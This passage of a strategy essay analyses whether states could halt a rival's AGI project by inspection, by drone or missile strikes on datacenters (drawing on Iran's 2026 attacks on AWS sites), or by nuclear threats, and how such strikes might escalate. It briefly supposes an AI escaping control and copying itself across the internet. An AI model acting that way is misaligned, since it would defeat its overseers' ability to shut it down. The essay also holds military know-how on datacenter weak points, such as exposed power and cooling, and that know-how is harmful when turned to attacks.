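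Daley describes how the same difficulty limited the first nuclear test ban. Only underground tests required on-site inspection, because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, was offering three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

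He applies this to a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set amount of compute. Datacenters would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint body would compare them with inventories of chips. This would be less restrictive than a ban, since each side could keep building as long as it warned the other. It might suit two governments that both fear being surprised. But a government that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

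Inspection could be part of a wider bargain, but the inspectors would learn more than whether the rival was complying. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also expose the other's weaknesses. Daley thinks AI makes this worse, because better AI would help inspectors both find an undeclared training run in a datacenter's logs and work out from the same logs how the rival trains its models. That gives the rival reason to hand over less.

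## What strikes on datacenters would achieve

A government that believes its rival has crossed the red line still has to judge how much a strike would help. The earlier examples assumed that it would remove 30% of the danger. A strike would not erase the knowledge of how to build an AI, so it would mainly delay the project. Its value depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do with the time.

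### Why datacenters look vulnerable

A large AI datacenter costs billions of dollars, fills several huge buildings and needs hundreds of megawatts of electricity. An IT professor cited in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) says such a site is very hard to hide. Most sites have guards, fences and cameras, but no defence against missiles. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that much of the power and cooling equipment stands in the open. An attack can therefore shut down a datacenter without damaging the chips. This is more useful for a quick result than a lasting one, because the owner can replace the cooling or move the chips to another building.

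During the Cold War, each side listed the other's airfields and missile silos as targets. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) argues that datacenters that train or run military AI could plausibly become targets too. It also suggests that rivals might stir up local opposition to datacenters and to the electricity and water projects that supply them. This would be slower than bombing but would be unlikely to provoke a war.

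### Iran's attack on Amazon's datacenters

Before dawn on March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) datacenters in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. This was probably the first time a country had deliberately attacked datacenters from the air.

AWS reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from fighting the fires. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", which are far enough apart that one accident should not disable two of them. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* explains that the design can survive the loss of one zone, but the drones knocked out two of the three in the UAE. Several large banks, two payment firms and a popular delivery app reported disruption. Bahrain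 lost one zone at first and a second in April, which took the whole region offline.

Two days after the attack, AWS said that repairs in the UAE were making progress. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that on September 15, six and a half months after the attack, AWS concluded it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, also from September, says that Amazon gave no timeline for recovery and that the UAE was considering putting datacenters underground.

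Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. Iran's Fars News Agency said the purpose was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy operations. American forces were reportedly using Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work during the war. But a doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech points out that American rules keep military data in the United States or on military bases unless somebody grants special permission. The researcher suggests Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its American ties or unsettle the world economy, or may simply have hit what it could. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at Bahrain and the UAE, and very few struck datacenters.

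The attack shows that drones can put commercial datacenters out of action for many months, and that backup arrangements designed for accidents can fail when several sites are hit together. It is much weaker evidence that strikes can stop an AI project. These were general cloud sites, and there is no sign that anyone was training a frontier model in them. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups. Amazon meanwhile planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

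An AI developer might find it harder to move than a bank did. A large training run needs tens of thousands of chips working closely together, and few companies have that many to spare. But the developer's government would be defending its own territory and could give the project priority over every other user.

### What a strike would leave behind

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers also save copies during training, so if an attack destroys their chips, they lose only the work since the last copy and can continue as soon as they find other chips.

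The algorithms survive too, in stored code and in the memories of researchers, most of whom work far from the datacenter. The company and its competitors have other datacenters, and factories are still making new chips.

If the strike comes after the AGI exists, a government with a saved copy could have it working again fairly soon, though on a smaller scale, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. If an AI has escaped control and copied itself across the internet, bombing the building where it was trained might destroy only one copy.

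### A model of the delay

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI?* (2026) estimates how long attacks on compute would hold a country back. Its author, whom Oscar Delaney mentored on the project, complains that people argue about whether states would dare to sabotage AI projects without knowing how much sabotage it would take. The model has four steps:

1. Set a target in *effective compute*, which combines the number of calculations with the quality of the algorithms. If a new method halves the calculations needed for a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The targets correspond to milestones defined by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including superintelligence.
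2. Forecast each country's supply of chips. A published forecast gives the growth of the world total, and Epoch AI's data give an estimate of how each country's chips are distributed among sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute and falls to 9% by the date of the strike, because the author expects the United States to restrict imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. Estimate how fast algorithms improve. More compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, which speeds up progress.
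4. Remove the compute that an attack would destroy, run the forecast again, and see how much later the country reaches the target.

The author tries three sizes of attack.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest datacenters or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from hitting datacenters. Hitting the supply chain gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only early in development |
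| Medium | Both together | The peak delay is not much longer, but later attacks keep more of their effect |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | Much longer delays |

Overall, the author suggests thinking of these attacks as causing a delay of roughly one to five years. In the scenarios, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never caused a delay of more than three years.

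The weak result for datacenters is surprising, since the author considers attacks that destroy as much as 90% of a country's compute, but it follows from how fast compute grows. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and plans to have 250 after one year and 625 after two. An attack destroys 90 units, but new chips keep arriving on schedule, so the country has 160 units after one year and 535 after two. Without the attack, it would have reached 535 only about two months earlier. The real delay would be longer, because the country also loses the research it would have done while it was short of chips, but the new chips still make up for most of the damage.

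The defender can also concentrate its surviving compute. In the model, the government may give nine-tenths of it to the leading company, which uses its whole share for AI research. Suppose that before the attack the company had 20 of the country's 100 units of compute and used 37% of them, the model's starting figure, to serve customers. That left 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroys 80 of the 100 units and the company receives nine-tenths of the remaining 20, it has 18 units for research. On these numbers, an attacker would have to destroy more than 86% of the country's compute to leave the company with less for research than it had before.

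The author finds that concentrating compute in the leading company nearly cancels the effect of the medium attack. It can also make the lighter attacks on the supply chain counterproductive. For example, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might frighten the US government into giving its leading company more compute than it would otherwise have had.

### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the defender keeps building as planned, whatever the cost. The author admits that investors and insurers would hesitate to pay for new datacenters after an attack, and that the government would have to decide whether to replace their money. If it did not, the delays would be longer. Amazon's experience is mixed evidence for this assumption. The company kept spending heavily elsewhere, but it had not restored service in Bahrain after half a year. New chips are little use without buildings,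 power and cooling, and an attack on a country's homeland would leave it fewer safe places to put them.

The delays also depend on how quickly algorithms improve when compute is scarce. The author assumes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI research increasingly speeds itself up. Losing chips would slow progress more if it depends more on very large experiments, and less if AI researchers need only a few thousand chips to find much better methods. Nobody has observed a full intelligence explosion, so the three-year limit is only a result from one model.

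The model covers physical attacks on compute and leaves out cyberattacks, economic sanctions and attacks on other targets. The author thinks some of these might still deter a rival, but says nobody knows how well. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on cyberattacks, so the result weakens the case for bombing datacenters more than the case for MAIM as a whole.

Even the modest delays require a large attack. The author conservatively estimates several dozen targets, counting both datacenters and the chip supply chain. This is fewer than the hundreds of AI-related targets in the RAND essay, but still a major military campaign. Dozens of strikes across a nuclear power's homeland would look like the start of a general war. If a few bombs could stop a project for several years, the attacking government could instead call the attack limited and offer to negotiate the next day.

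### Striking early or striking late

An attack on the chip supply chain works best before most of the chips a project needs have been made. Early on there are also fewer datacenters to hit. By the time people can see powerful AI at work, the developer may already have installed enough chips to finish the project, and the attacker would then have to strike those chips directly.

The evidence, by contrast, gets stronger as superintelligence approaches. Years beforehand, a government has only forecasts and arguments. In the last year, it may have obtained stolen test results and seen models improve themselves.

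This can leave a state with no good moment to strike, as the earlier inequality shows. If the feared loss is still 100 and the expected harm from striking is still 12, a strike is worth making only if it prevents an expected loss of more than 12. Early on, a strike might remove 30% of the danger, but the government puts the chance of the loss at only 20%, so the strike prevents 6. Later the government puts the chance at 60%, but a strike now removes only 15% of the danger, so it prevents 9. Removing 30% of the danger when the chance is put at 60% would prevent 18 and justify a strike, but by the time the government has the evidence for that estimate, a strike can no longer remove that much.

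A later strike would probably also cause more harm, since the attacker would have to hit more sites. This is a problem for a red line drawn at automated AI research, which the rival might not cross until late in development. A limit on compute would let a state act much earlier, but it would then be threatening war over what looks like ordinary business.

### What people could do with the delay

A one-year delay could be valuable late in an AI race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses an AI Futures Project estimate that it would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A one-year delay would extend that period to 30 months.

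*Agreements Have a Clock* also distinguishes two kinds of danger. *State hazard* builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in use. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. The developer still has to take the same steps after a delay, so the delay reduces step hazard only if people learn to take them more safely. Meanwhile, state hazard from the models already in use keeps building up.

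If safety research and diplomacy remove a tenth of the remaining danger in each year of delay, a two-year delay removes 19% of the original danger and a three-year delay removes 27%. With the earlier figures (an even chance of a loss of 100, and harm of 12 from the strike), a strike has to remove more than 24% of the danger to prevent more harm than it causes, so three years would be just enough and two would not.

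But a country under attack may not spend the time on safety. The strike model predicts that it would move its projects into hardened sites under military control and work on capabilities to defeat the attacker. If this raised the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 55% before the three years of safety work began, the strike would remove only about 20% of the original danger. The attacker would have gained three years but started a war, and would be worse off than if it had done nothing.

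The same delay may be more useful to a government that mainly fears domination by a rival. If the rival is only a few months ahead, a short delay may be enough for the government to finish first. The delay would not reduce the danger of losing control of AI, and might increase it, since both sides would then be racing during a war.

### Why the United States and China face different choices

The United States has far more AI compute to attack than China, but China would have much more trouble replacing what it lost. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI datacenters, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to remain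 far behind until at least 2028.

China is shorter of chips than of datacenter buildings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in China, across more than 1,000 facilities, and 56 gigawatts in the United States. These totals include datacenters that have little to do with AI. The gap in chips is much wider. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, its main American competitor.

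Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. Epoch AI calculates that in 2028 Huawei could smuggle in ten times the usable memory it gets at home and still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. So after an attack, China could probably find space for new chips long before it had the chips themselves.

An American attack on Chinese territory would also miss the compute that Chinese companies rent in other countries. That compute is equivalent to about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post. Export rules are a much safer way to reduce that number, and if the United States can slow China with them, it has less reason to bomb datacenters. *AI* (Parekh, 2026),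 a newsletter post from late November, describes a new American effort to cut off smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

China has no comparable leverage over American compute, and the strike model's author considers a Chinese attack almost infeasible. China would have to destroy many more targets, with armed forces less able to strike across an ocean. It also relies on imported Nvidia chips, so wrecking the factories that supply American companies would damage its own AI industry. If the United States retaliated by destroying Chinese datacenters, China could end up further behind than before.

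So the country that is behind has more reason to want a delay but is less able to cause one. A Chinese attack could still be useful to China in some cases. Parekh puts the American lead at about nine months. If an attack set American developers back by a year and China somehow avoided a similar attack in return, China could take the lead, even though the attack would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence.

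A nuclear power with almost no AI industry would not have to worry about losing its own datacenters. In a hypothetical scenario presented with the strike model, the leader of such a country threatens both the American and the Chinese projects to gain time to negotiate before either finishes.

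## How a nuclear-armed target might retaliate

In the earlier examples, a strike had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. Nobody can measure that chance, but it depends heavily on how the target country responds. Its leaders could absorb the loss, attack the attacker's datacenters, widen the conventional war, or threaten or use nuclear weapons.

### From absorbing a strike to nuclear war

A government that has lost some datacenters may have good reasons to do little in response. Its developers probably still have their model weights and other chips to run them on, and a war would further delay its AI project. If the attack was covert, the government can call it an accident to avoid public pressure to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive such attacks. The term "riding out" comes from nuclear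 strategy, where it means surviving a first strike before deciding how to respond.

A target that doesn't retaliate immediately may be moving its remaining chips somewhere safer and planning to retaliate once it has AGI. Since new chips keep arriving, the attacker would also have to strike repeatedly to hold the project back, and a government can leave one raid unanswered more easily than a raid every month.

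The most proportionate response is to attack the other side's datacenters. The United States could do this to China, but China would struggle to reach datacenters across the Pacific with conventional weapons. If Russia were the attacker, the target would have few large AI datacenters to hit in return. A target that can't reply in kind has to choose between a weaker response, such as hacking, and an attack on a different kind of target. For China, American bases in Japan and Guam are much easier to reach than a datacenter in Tennessee. But a missile strike on a base in Japan would kill soldiers and bring in a third country, even if the original raid had killed almost nobody.

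Once the two armed forces are fighting, a government might use its nuclear weapons because it is losing or because it thinks the enemy is about to destroy them. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that NATO's conventional operations could unintentionally threaten Soviet nuclear submarines and radars. A campaign against dozens of inland datacenters carries the same danger, since the attacker would probably have to get past radars and air defences that also protect nuclear forces. The target would see those defences failing and would have only the attacker's word that datacenters were the goal.

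Suppose the target would lose 100 if it launched first, 130 if it waited and a disarming attack came, and nothing if it waited and no attack came. Waiting is then better unless it thinks a disarming attack is more than 77% likely, so a government deciding calmly would launch everything only if it were very afraid of such an attack. It would put its forces on alert at a much lower level of fear, though, and the attacker might read the alert as preparation for a launch and raise its own estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike.

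Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to strike, even if the fear is unjustified. They also point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. A government that had just discovered intruders in its AI laboratories would have to wonder whether its nuclear command network had been breached too.

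### What the declared doctrines cover

Nuclear states publish some of the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. None of these conditions mentions AI datacenters, so a government planning a strike would have to work out whether a broader condition covers them.

The American text that comes closest to covering a strike on a datacenter is the first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. It said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States or its allies. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this unprecedented. The 2010 review also used the term, but the two reviews differ greatly in what qualifies as extreme. A large AI datacenter is plainly civilian infrastructure, although officials could argue about whether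 losing one was significant enough.

Under the Biden administration, the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* left out those examples but kept the phrase "extreme circumstances". It added that nuclear weapons deter not only nuclear attacks but also "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". The department considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but rejected the idea because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic-level damage. Destroying a single datacenter probably wouldn't do that much damage today. It might if the government believed that the AI inside would decide which country led the world, and a rival that believed the same thing would want to bomb it.

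In August 2026 NBC News reported that the Pentagon was drafting a classified new strategy. Five people familiar with the plans said it emphasised the possible use of shorter-range tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia, according to the extract in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/6/26* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has long argued that adversaries would not believe an American threat to launch long-range weapons at their nuclear forces.

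Discussing the review at a conference in Omaha on August 5, Colby said he had "no announcement of any kind of change" and that the public would not see it, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, told reporters the same day that declared policy had not changed. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) notes that neither man made clear whether the new weapons would be for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one. Colby told the Senate in September that the Pentagon was increasing the president's options for deterring or answering "a nuclear contingency", according to testimony published in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). Read literally, that phrase excludes a conventional raid on a datacenter.

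The new strategy could also affect a datacenter crisis. For decades American planners have had to prepare for "damage limitation", which the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) describes as a massive attack to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible. As long as China knows that such plans exist, it has reason to suspect that an American air campaign is the start of such an attack. Colby reportedly wants to give damage limitation less emphasis, and he said in Omaha that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other because both have nuclear weapons. This might reassure Chinese officials if they believed it. But Ankit Panda, a nuclear analyst at Carnegie, told Breaking Defense that the United States would still keep the means to limit damage from either Russia or China, and had only put off the problem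 of doing both at once.

Russia's conditions are broader. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), which Vladimir Putin approved on November 19, 2024, allows nuclear use in several situations that a datacenter strike might resemble:

- Conventional aggression that creates "a critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.
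- Attacks on critically important state or military infrastructure, if losing it would disrupt a nuclear response.
- Reliable data that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed the Russian border.

The Belfer Center at Harvard points out that under the previous version, from 2020, a conventional attack had to put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy. A raid on a commercial datacenter would not easily meet even the newer test. But a large raid could meet the last condition while the bombers were still in the air, before Moscow knew their targets. The doctrine also treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by all of it, so a state that joined Yudkowsky's coalition could not count on staying out of the war, even if other members did the bombing.

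When China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances, and it has repeated the promise ever since. On its face, the promise rules out a nuclear response to any conventional attack, including one on every AI datacenter in the country. But the US Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that China's growing arsenal might let it adopt new strategies, including limited first use. A Chinese military textbook from 2004 also discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy used conventional weapons against nuclear facilities, the capital or major economic centres. That passage is about threats rather than nuclear use, and a textbook does not replace a government's declared policy, but an attacker would be unwise to treat the promise as a guarantee.

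### How far the doctrines bind

No outside body can enforce any of these texts. Putin's text binds the Russian agencies involved in nuclear deterrence, but it leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, and the government may adjust it as circumstances change. It also makes uncertainty about the scale, time and place of nuclear use a principle of Russian policy. American declarations change with administrations. According to Liang, Congress must by law receive a summary of changes to the president's guidance on using nuclear weapons 60 days before they take effect, but the law does not require the government to inform the rival.

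The Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. After the Cold War, researchers found East German military records of exercises in which Warsaw Pact forces used nuclear weapons early in a war. Western governments doubted the promise at the time, and the records suggest they were right.

A government may also announce a lower threshold for nuclear use in order to frighten people. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, describes the 2024 revision as another attempt to intimidate NATO states into dropping their support for Ukraine. It concludes that Russia lowered its declared threshold without making nuclear use in that war more likely.

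Doctrine still has some effect because it guides which weapons a state buys and which plans its officers rehearse. A president without a plan for limited nuclear use has to choose between a massive nuclear attack and conventional weapons. If Colby gets the forces he wants, a future president will have more choices in between, regardless of the published policy on when to use them.

### Attacks that nuclear states have suffered

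Since 1969, several nuclear-armed states have come under conventional attack on territory they considered their own, and none of them responded with nuclear weapons.

| Attack | Scale | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Sino-Soviet border, March 1969 | Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards on a river island that both countries claimed. About 60 Soviet soldiers died there that month. | Soviet artillery and rocket fire, more clashes over the summer, then talks |
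| Kursk, August 2024 | Ukrainian troops seized about 1,000 square kilometres of western Russia. | A conventional counteroffensive that took more than eight months, with North Korean help |
| Russian air bases, June 2025 | Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks inside Russia. It claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. | Heavy missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities |
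| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | India struck nine sites after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and later struck Pakistani air bases. | Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft and attacked Indian bases. A ceasefire followed on the fourth day. |

Ukraine's invasion of Kursk is probably the strongest evidence against the view that nuclear weapons protect a state's own territory. Foreign troops had not held Russian territory since the Second World War. Ukrainian troops were still in Kursk when Putin approved the new doctrine, which allows nuclear use in response to some threats to Russia's territorial integrity. Russian officials had repeatedly warned Ukraine's backers about nuclear war, but Putin treated the invasion as a security problem and spent months pushing the Ukrainians out with infantry and artillery.

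The attack on the air bases affected Russia's nuclear forces more directly, because some of the aircraft were long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. It arguably met the condition in Russia's nuclear doctrine about attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response. But Russia relies mainly on missiles in silos, on trucks and in submarines, which the drones did not hit. It could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after losing some bombers, so it had little reason to fear that a disarming attack was under way.

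Pakistan had more reason to worry. It has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and one of the bases India hit is near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. During the fighting, Pakistani officials said the body in charge of those weapons would meet, but the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The crisis ended within hours, after American and other diplomats phoned both governments.

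In the autumn of 1969, after the Soviet Union hinted that it might strike China's nuclear sites, China moved its leaders out of Beijing and put its armed forces, including its small missile force, on alert. Many Chinese leaders seem to have feared that the Soviet negotiators' trip to Beijing was cover for a surprise attack, but no attack came. China had held nuclear weapons for only five years, and fear for the safety of those weapons affected its behaviour far more than the border fighting had.

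These cases show that a nuclear state can suffer a serious conventional attack at home and keep its response conventional, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would. If each of the four attacks had carried a 13% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been about a 57% chance that all four ended without one. In the earlier example with a feared loss of 100, 13% is also the risk at which a strike stops being worthwhile, so a would-be attacker can't tell from these cases whether its own risk is above or below that threshold.

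The attackers also had limited aims. China wanted to resist Soviet pressure on the border, Ukraine wanted to relieve its own front and reduce the bombing of its cities, and India wanted to punish militants and the state it blamed for them. None was trying to deny its target a future as a great power. A government that believed such a future depended on AGI would have far more at stake in a datacenter than Russia had in about a hundred towns and villages.

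In one respect, China would have more reason for restraint than Russia has had in Ukraine. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could have used one without facing a Ukrainian nuclear reply, and it still held back. If the United States bombed Chinese datacenters, China would know that any nuclear response could lead to American nuclear strikes on its cities.

### A nuclear shield over datacenters

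A state could try to protect its AGI project by announcing that it would answer any attack with nuclear weapons. This threat is easier to believe than most because the state would be defending its own territory and asking rivals only to leave it alone. But it would have to carry out the threat after the datacenters had been destroyed, when retaliating could no longer save them.

In the earlier example, the project was worth 50 to its owner and a strike destroyed 30% of that value, a loss of 15. The owner would lose about 100 in a nuclear war. Firing nuclear weapons would not bring the datacenters back, so a calm leader would not fire them, and the attacker can work this out. According to Liang, Colby made a similar point in Omaha about American long-range weapons. He said that using them might cause a catastrophe "way out of proportion to whatever we're fighting about", but that political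 leaders would more plausibly refuse to use them.

A shield doesn't need to be fully believable, however. The attacker stays home if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is high enough, and in the notation used earlier the risk has to exceed:

(d·q·L − C) / N

With the earlier figures (a strike that removes 30% of the danger, an even chance of the loss, other costs of 2, and nuclear war at 100), the risk of nuclear war needed to deter the attacker depends on how much it fears the AGI. If the feared loss is 100, a 13% risk is enough. If the loss is 200, the risk has to reach 28%. If the attacker thinks the AGI will cause human extinction and counts that as 1,000, the threshold is 148%, so even certain nuclear retaliation would not deter the attacker.

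Nuclear weapons therefore most effectively deter a rival that fears AGI moderately, and such a rival would be reluctant to attack anyway. They do not deter a government that shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger, like the allies in his Russian scenario, if a strike would remove a reasonable share of that danger.

A datacenter's owner can try to make an attack seem riskier to the attacker. It could acquire tactical nuclear weapons and plan to use one against the forces that carried out the raid, since a president might be more willing to order that than an attack on cities. It could also run part of its nuclear command or early-warning system in the same buildings as its AGI project, so that an attack on the project would also hit the nuclear system. Russia's doctrine allows for nuclear use after an attack that would disrupt its nuclear response, and a datacenter shared in this way might meet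 that condition. However, a small act of sabotage or an accidental fire there could also look like the start of a nuclear war.

China could not threaten nuclear retaliation for a non-nuclear attack on its datacenters without abandoning the pledge it has maintained for more than sixty years not to use nuclear weapons first. It might prefer to keep the pledge and let American officials go on doubting it. The United States has long refused to rule out first use and could cite that refusal to support such a threat, but few people would believe that it would start a nuclear war over a hacked training run.

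### The dispute over whether MAIM would cause a war

One of the main critiques of MAIM, by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, centres on the danger of escalation. They argue that since nobody would know when a rival's AI had become dangerous, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They expect standing threats of sabotage to keep both sides permanently close to war, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* presents those threats as a way to keep states calm.

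In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates the critique and adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. He argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM makes attacking first the official policy. He also thinks the threat rewards speed, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike. If he is right, a threatened developer has reason to rush and its rival has reason to strike early. If only nuclear weapons could hit enough targets, as he and his colleagues believe, a threat to stop a rival's AI by force comes close to a nuclear ultimatum. That conclusion may be too strong, given the strike model's lower count of targets.

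Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. A state that can't see what its rival is doing may panic even if no one had proposed MAIM. They also reject the complaint that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and the saboteur as defending itself. That may be a fair moral argument, but it does little to reduce the risk of escalation, because the target will think that it is the one defending itself and respond accordingly.

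The more practical answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that a state can start low on the escalation ladder. Sabotaging a training run kills nobody, can stay secret and gives the target time to negotiate. To support this approach, the paper proposes that rivals discuss the ladder in advance and keep large datacenters away from cities.

Less severe steps would probably reduce the risk from the first attack, but they do less to prevent further escalation. India described its opening strikes in May 2025 as measured and non-escalatory, and said it had avoided Pakistani military sites. Within four days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. They stopped partly because of pressure from the United States, which both had reason to listen to. In a war between the United States and China, no outside power would have comparable influence over both.

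Remote sites also have a drawback, because governments put missile silos in empty country too. China has built a large silo field in Inner Mongolia, the region where Huawei has its Horinger datacenter. A missile strike on a datacenter in such a region would kill fewer civilians than one on Shanghai, but Chinese officers would have more reason to fear that the missiles were aimed at the silos. A government that wanted its datacenters to be safe to strike would have to keep them away from both its cities and its nuclear forces.

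The two camps disagree most directly about hardening. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, and to keep enough ways of retaliating that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because a heavily protected and secret project would invite panic. Hardening makes a strike less worthwhile, which should discourage a moderately fearful rival. But a rival that expects extinction may conclude that it needs a larger attack, or that it must attack before the hardening is finished.

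## Whether nuclear threats can make a state stop

Iran disabled several of Amazon's datacenters with drones and conventional explosives, so a state does not need nuclear weapons to wreck one. A datacenter buried deep underground might be an exception. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann list destroying hardened targets among the few tasks for which nuclear weapons are better than conventional ones. But most large AI datacenters are ordinary buildings above ground, so a nuclear threat against them would have to add something other than the ability to destroy them.

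A nuclear threat could add punishment. In the earlier example of a project worth 50, a punishment of 20 was never enough to make the owner stop, but a punishment of 100 could be. Few conventional threats would hurt a great power that much, but the harm from nuclear war in the same example was 100.

Nuclear weapons could also protect an attacker while it uses conventional ones. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that a state can use nuclear threats to deter its opponent from using nuclear weapons, and may then be more willing to use its conventional forces. A government that had just bombed a datacenter could warn that it would answer any nuclear reply in kind, which is easy to believe because it is the ordinary second-strike threat. Pakistan seems to have relied on something similar in 1999, a year after its first nuclear tests, when its troops crossed into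 the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control but fought hard to expel the Pakistani troops, and Pakistan eventually had to withdraw.

In the earlier example with a feared loss of 100, a conventional strike stopped being worthwhile once the risk of nuclear war reached 13%. A warning from the attacker that cut this risk from 15% to 10% would therefore make the strike worthwhile. But the datacenter's owner can issue the same warning, and both sides may then feel safe enough to fight a conventional war. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox.

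### Why a nuclear ultimatum is hard to believe

Suppose a government goes further and says it will use nuclear weapons first unless its rival stops building an AGI. The rival will ask whether the government would gain from such an attack. A nuclear attack might hit more sites and remove 60% of the danger, twice as much as a conventional strike. But it might also carry an 80% risk of general nuclear war, because the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If such a war counts as a harm of 100, and lost allies and other harms add 10, the attack's expected harm is 90. If the project has an even chance of causing the feared loss, the attack is worthwhile only if that loss is above 300, or three times as bad as a nuclear war, compared with 80 for the conventional strike.

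On these numbers, a government that fears domination by its rival is almost certainly bluffing. A government that expects human extinction might not be.

The attack would also be far out of proportion, since the rival has killed nobody, may have broken no treaty, and may fail in its project anyway. Sechser and Fuhrmann expect that a state that used nuclear weapons to coerce another would face sanctions and isolation, drive other countries to build their own bombs, and unite them against it. They argue that coercers rarely have enough at stake to accept these consequences. A state making demands usually wants a piece of territory or a change of policy, while a state defending itself may be fighting for survival.

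Someone with Yudkowsky's beliefs could fairly answer that AGI is the exception, since a government that expects AGI to kill everyone has as much at stake as any defender. There is no historical case to test this against, because no government has yet made a demand for that reason. But for the threat to work, the target would have to believe that the government expects this.

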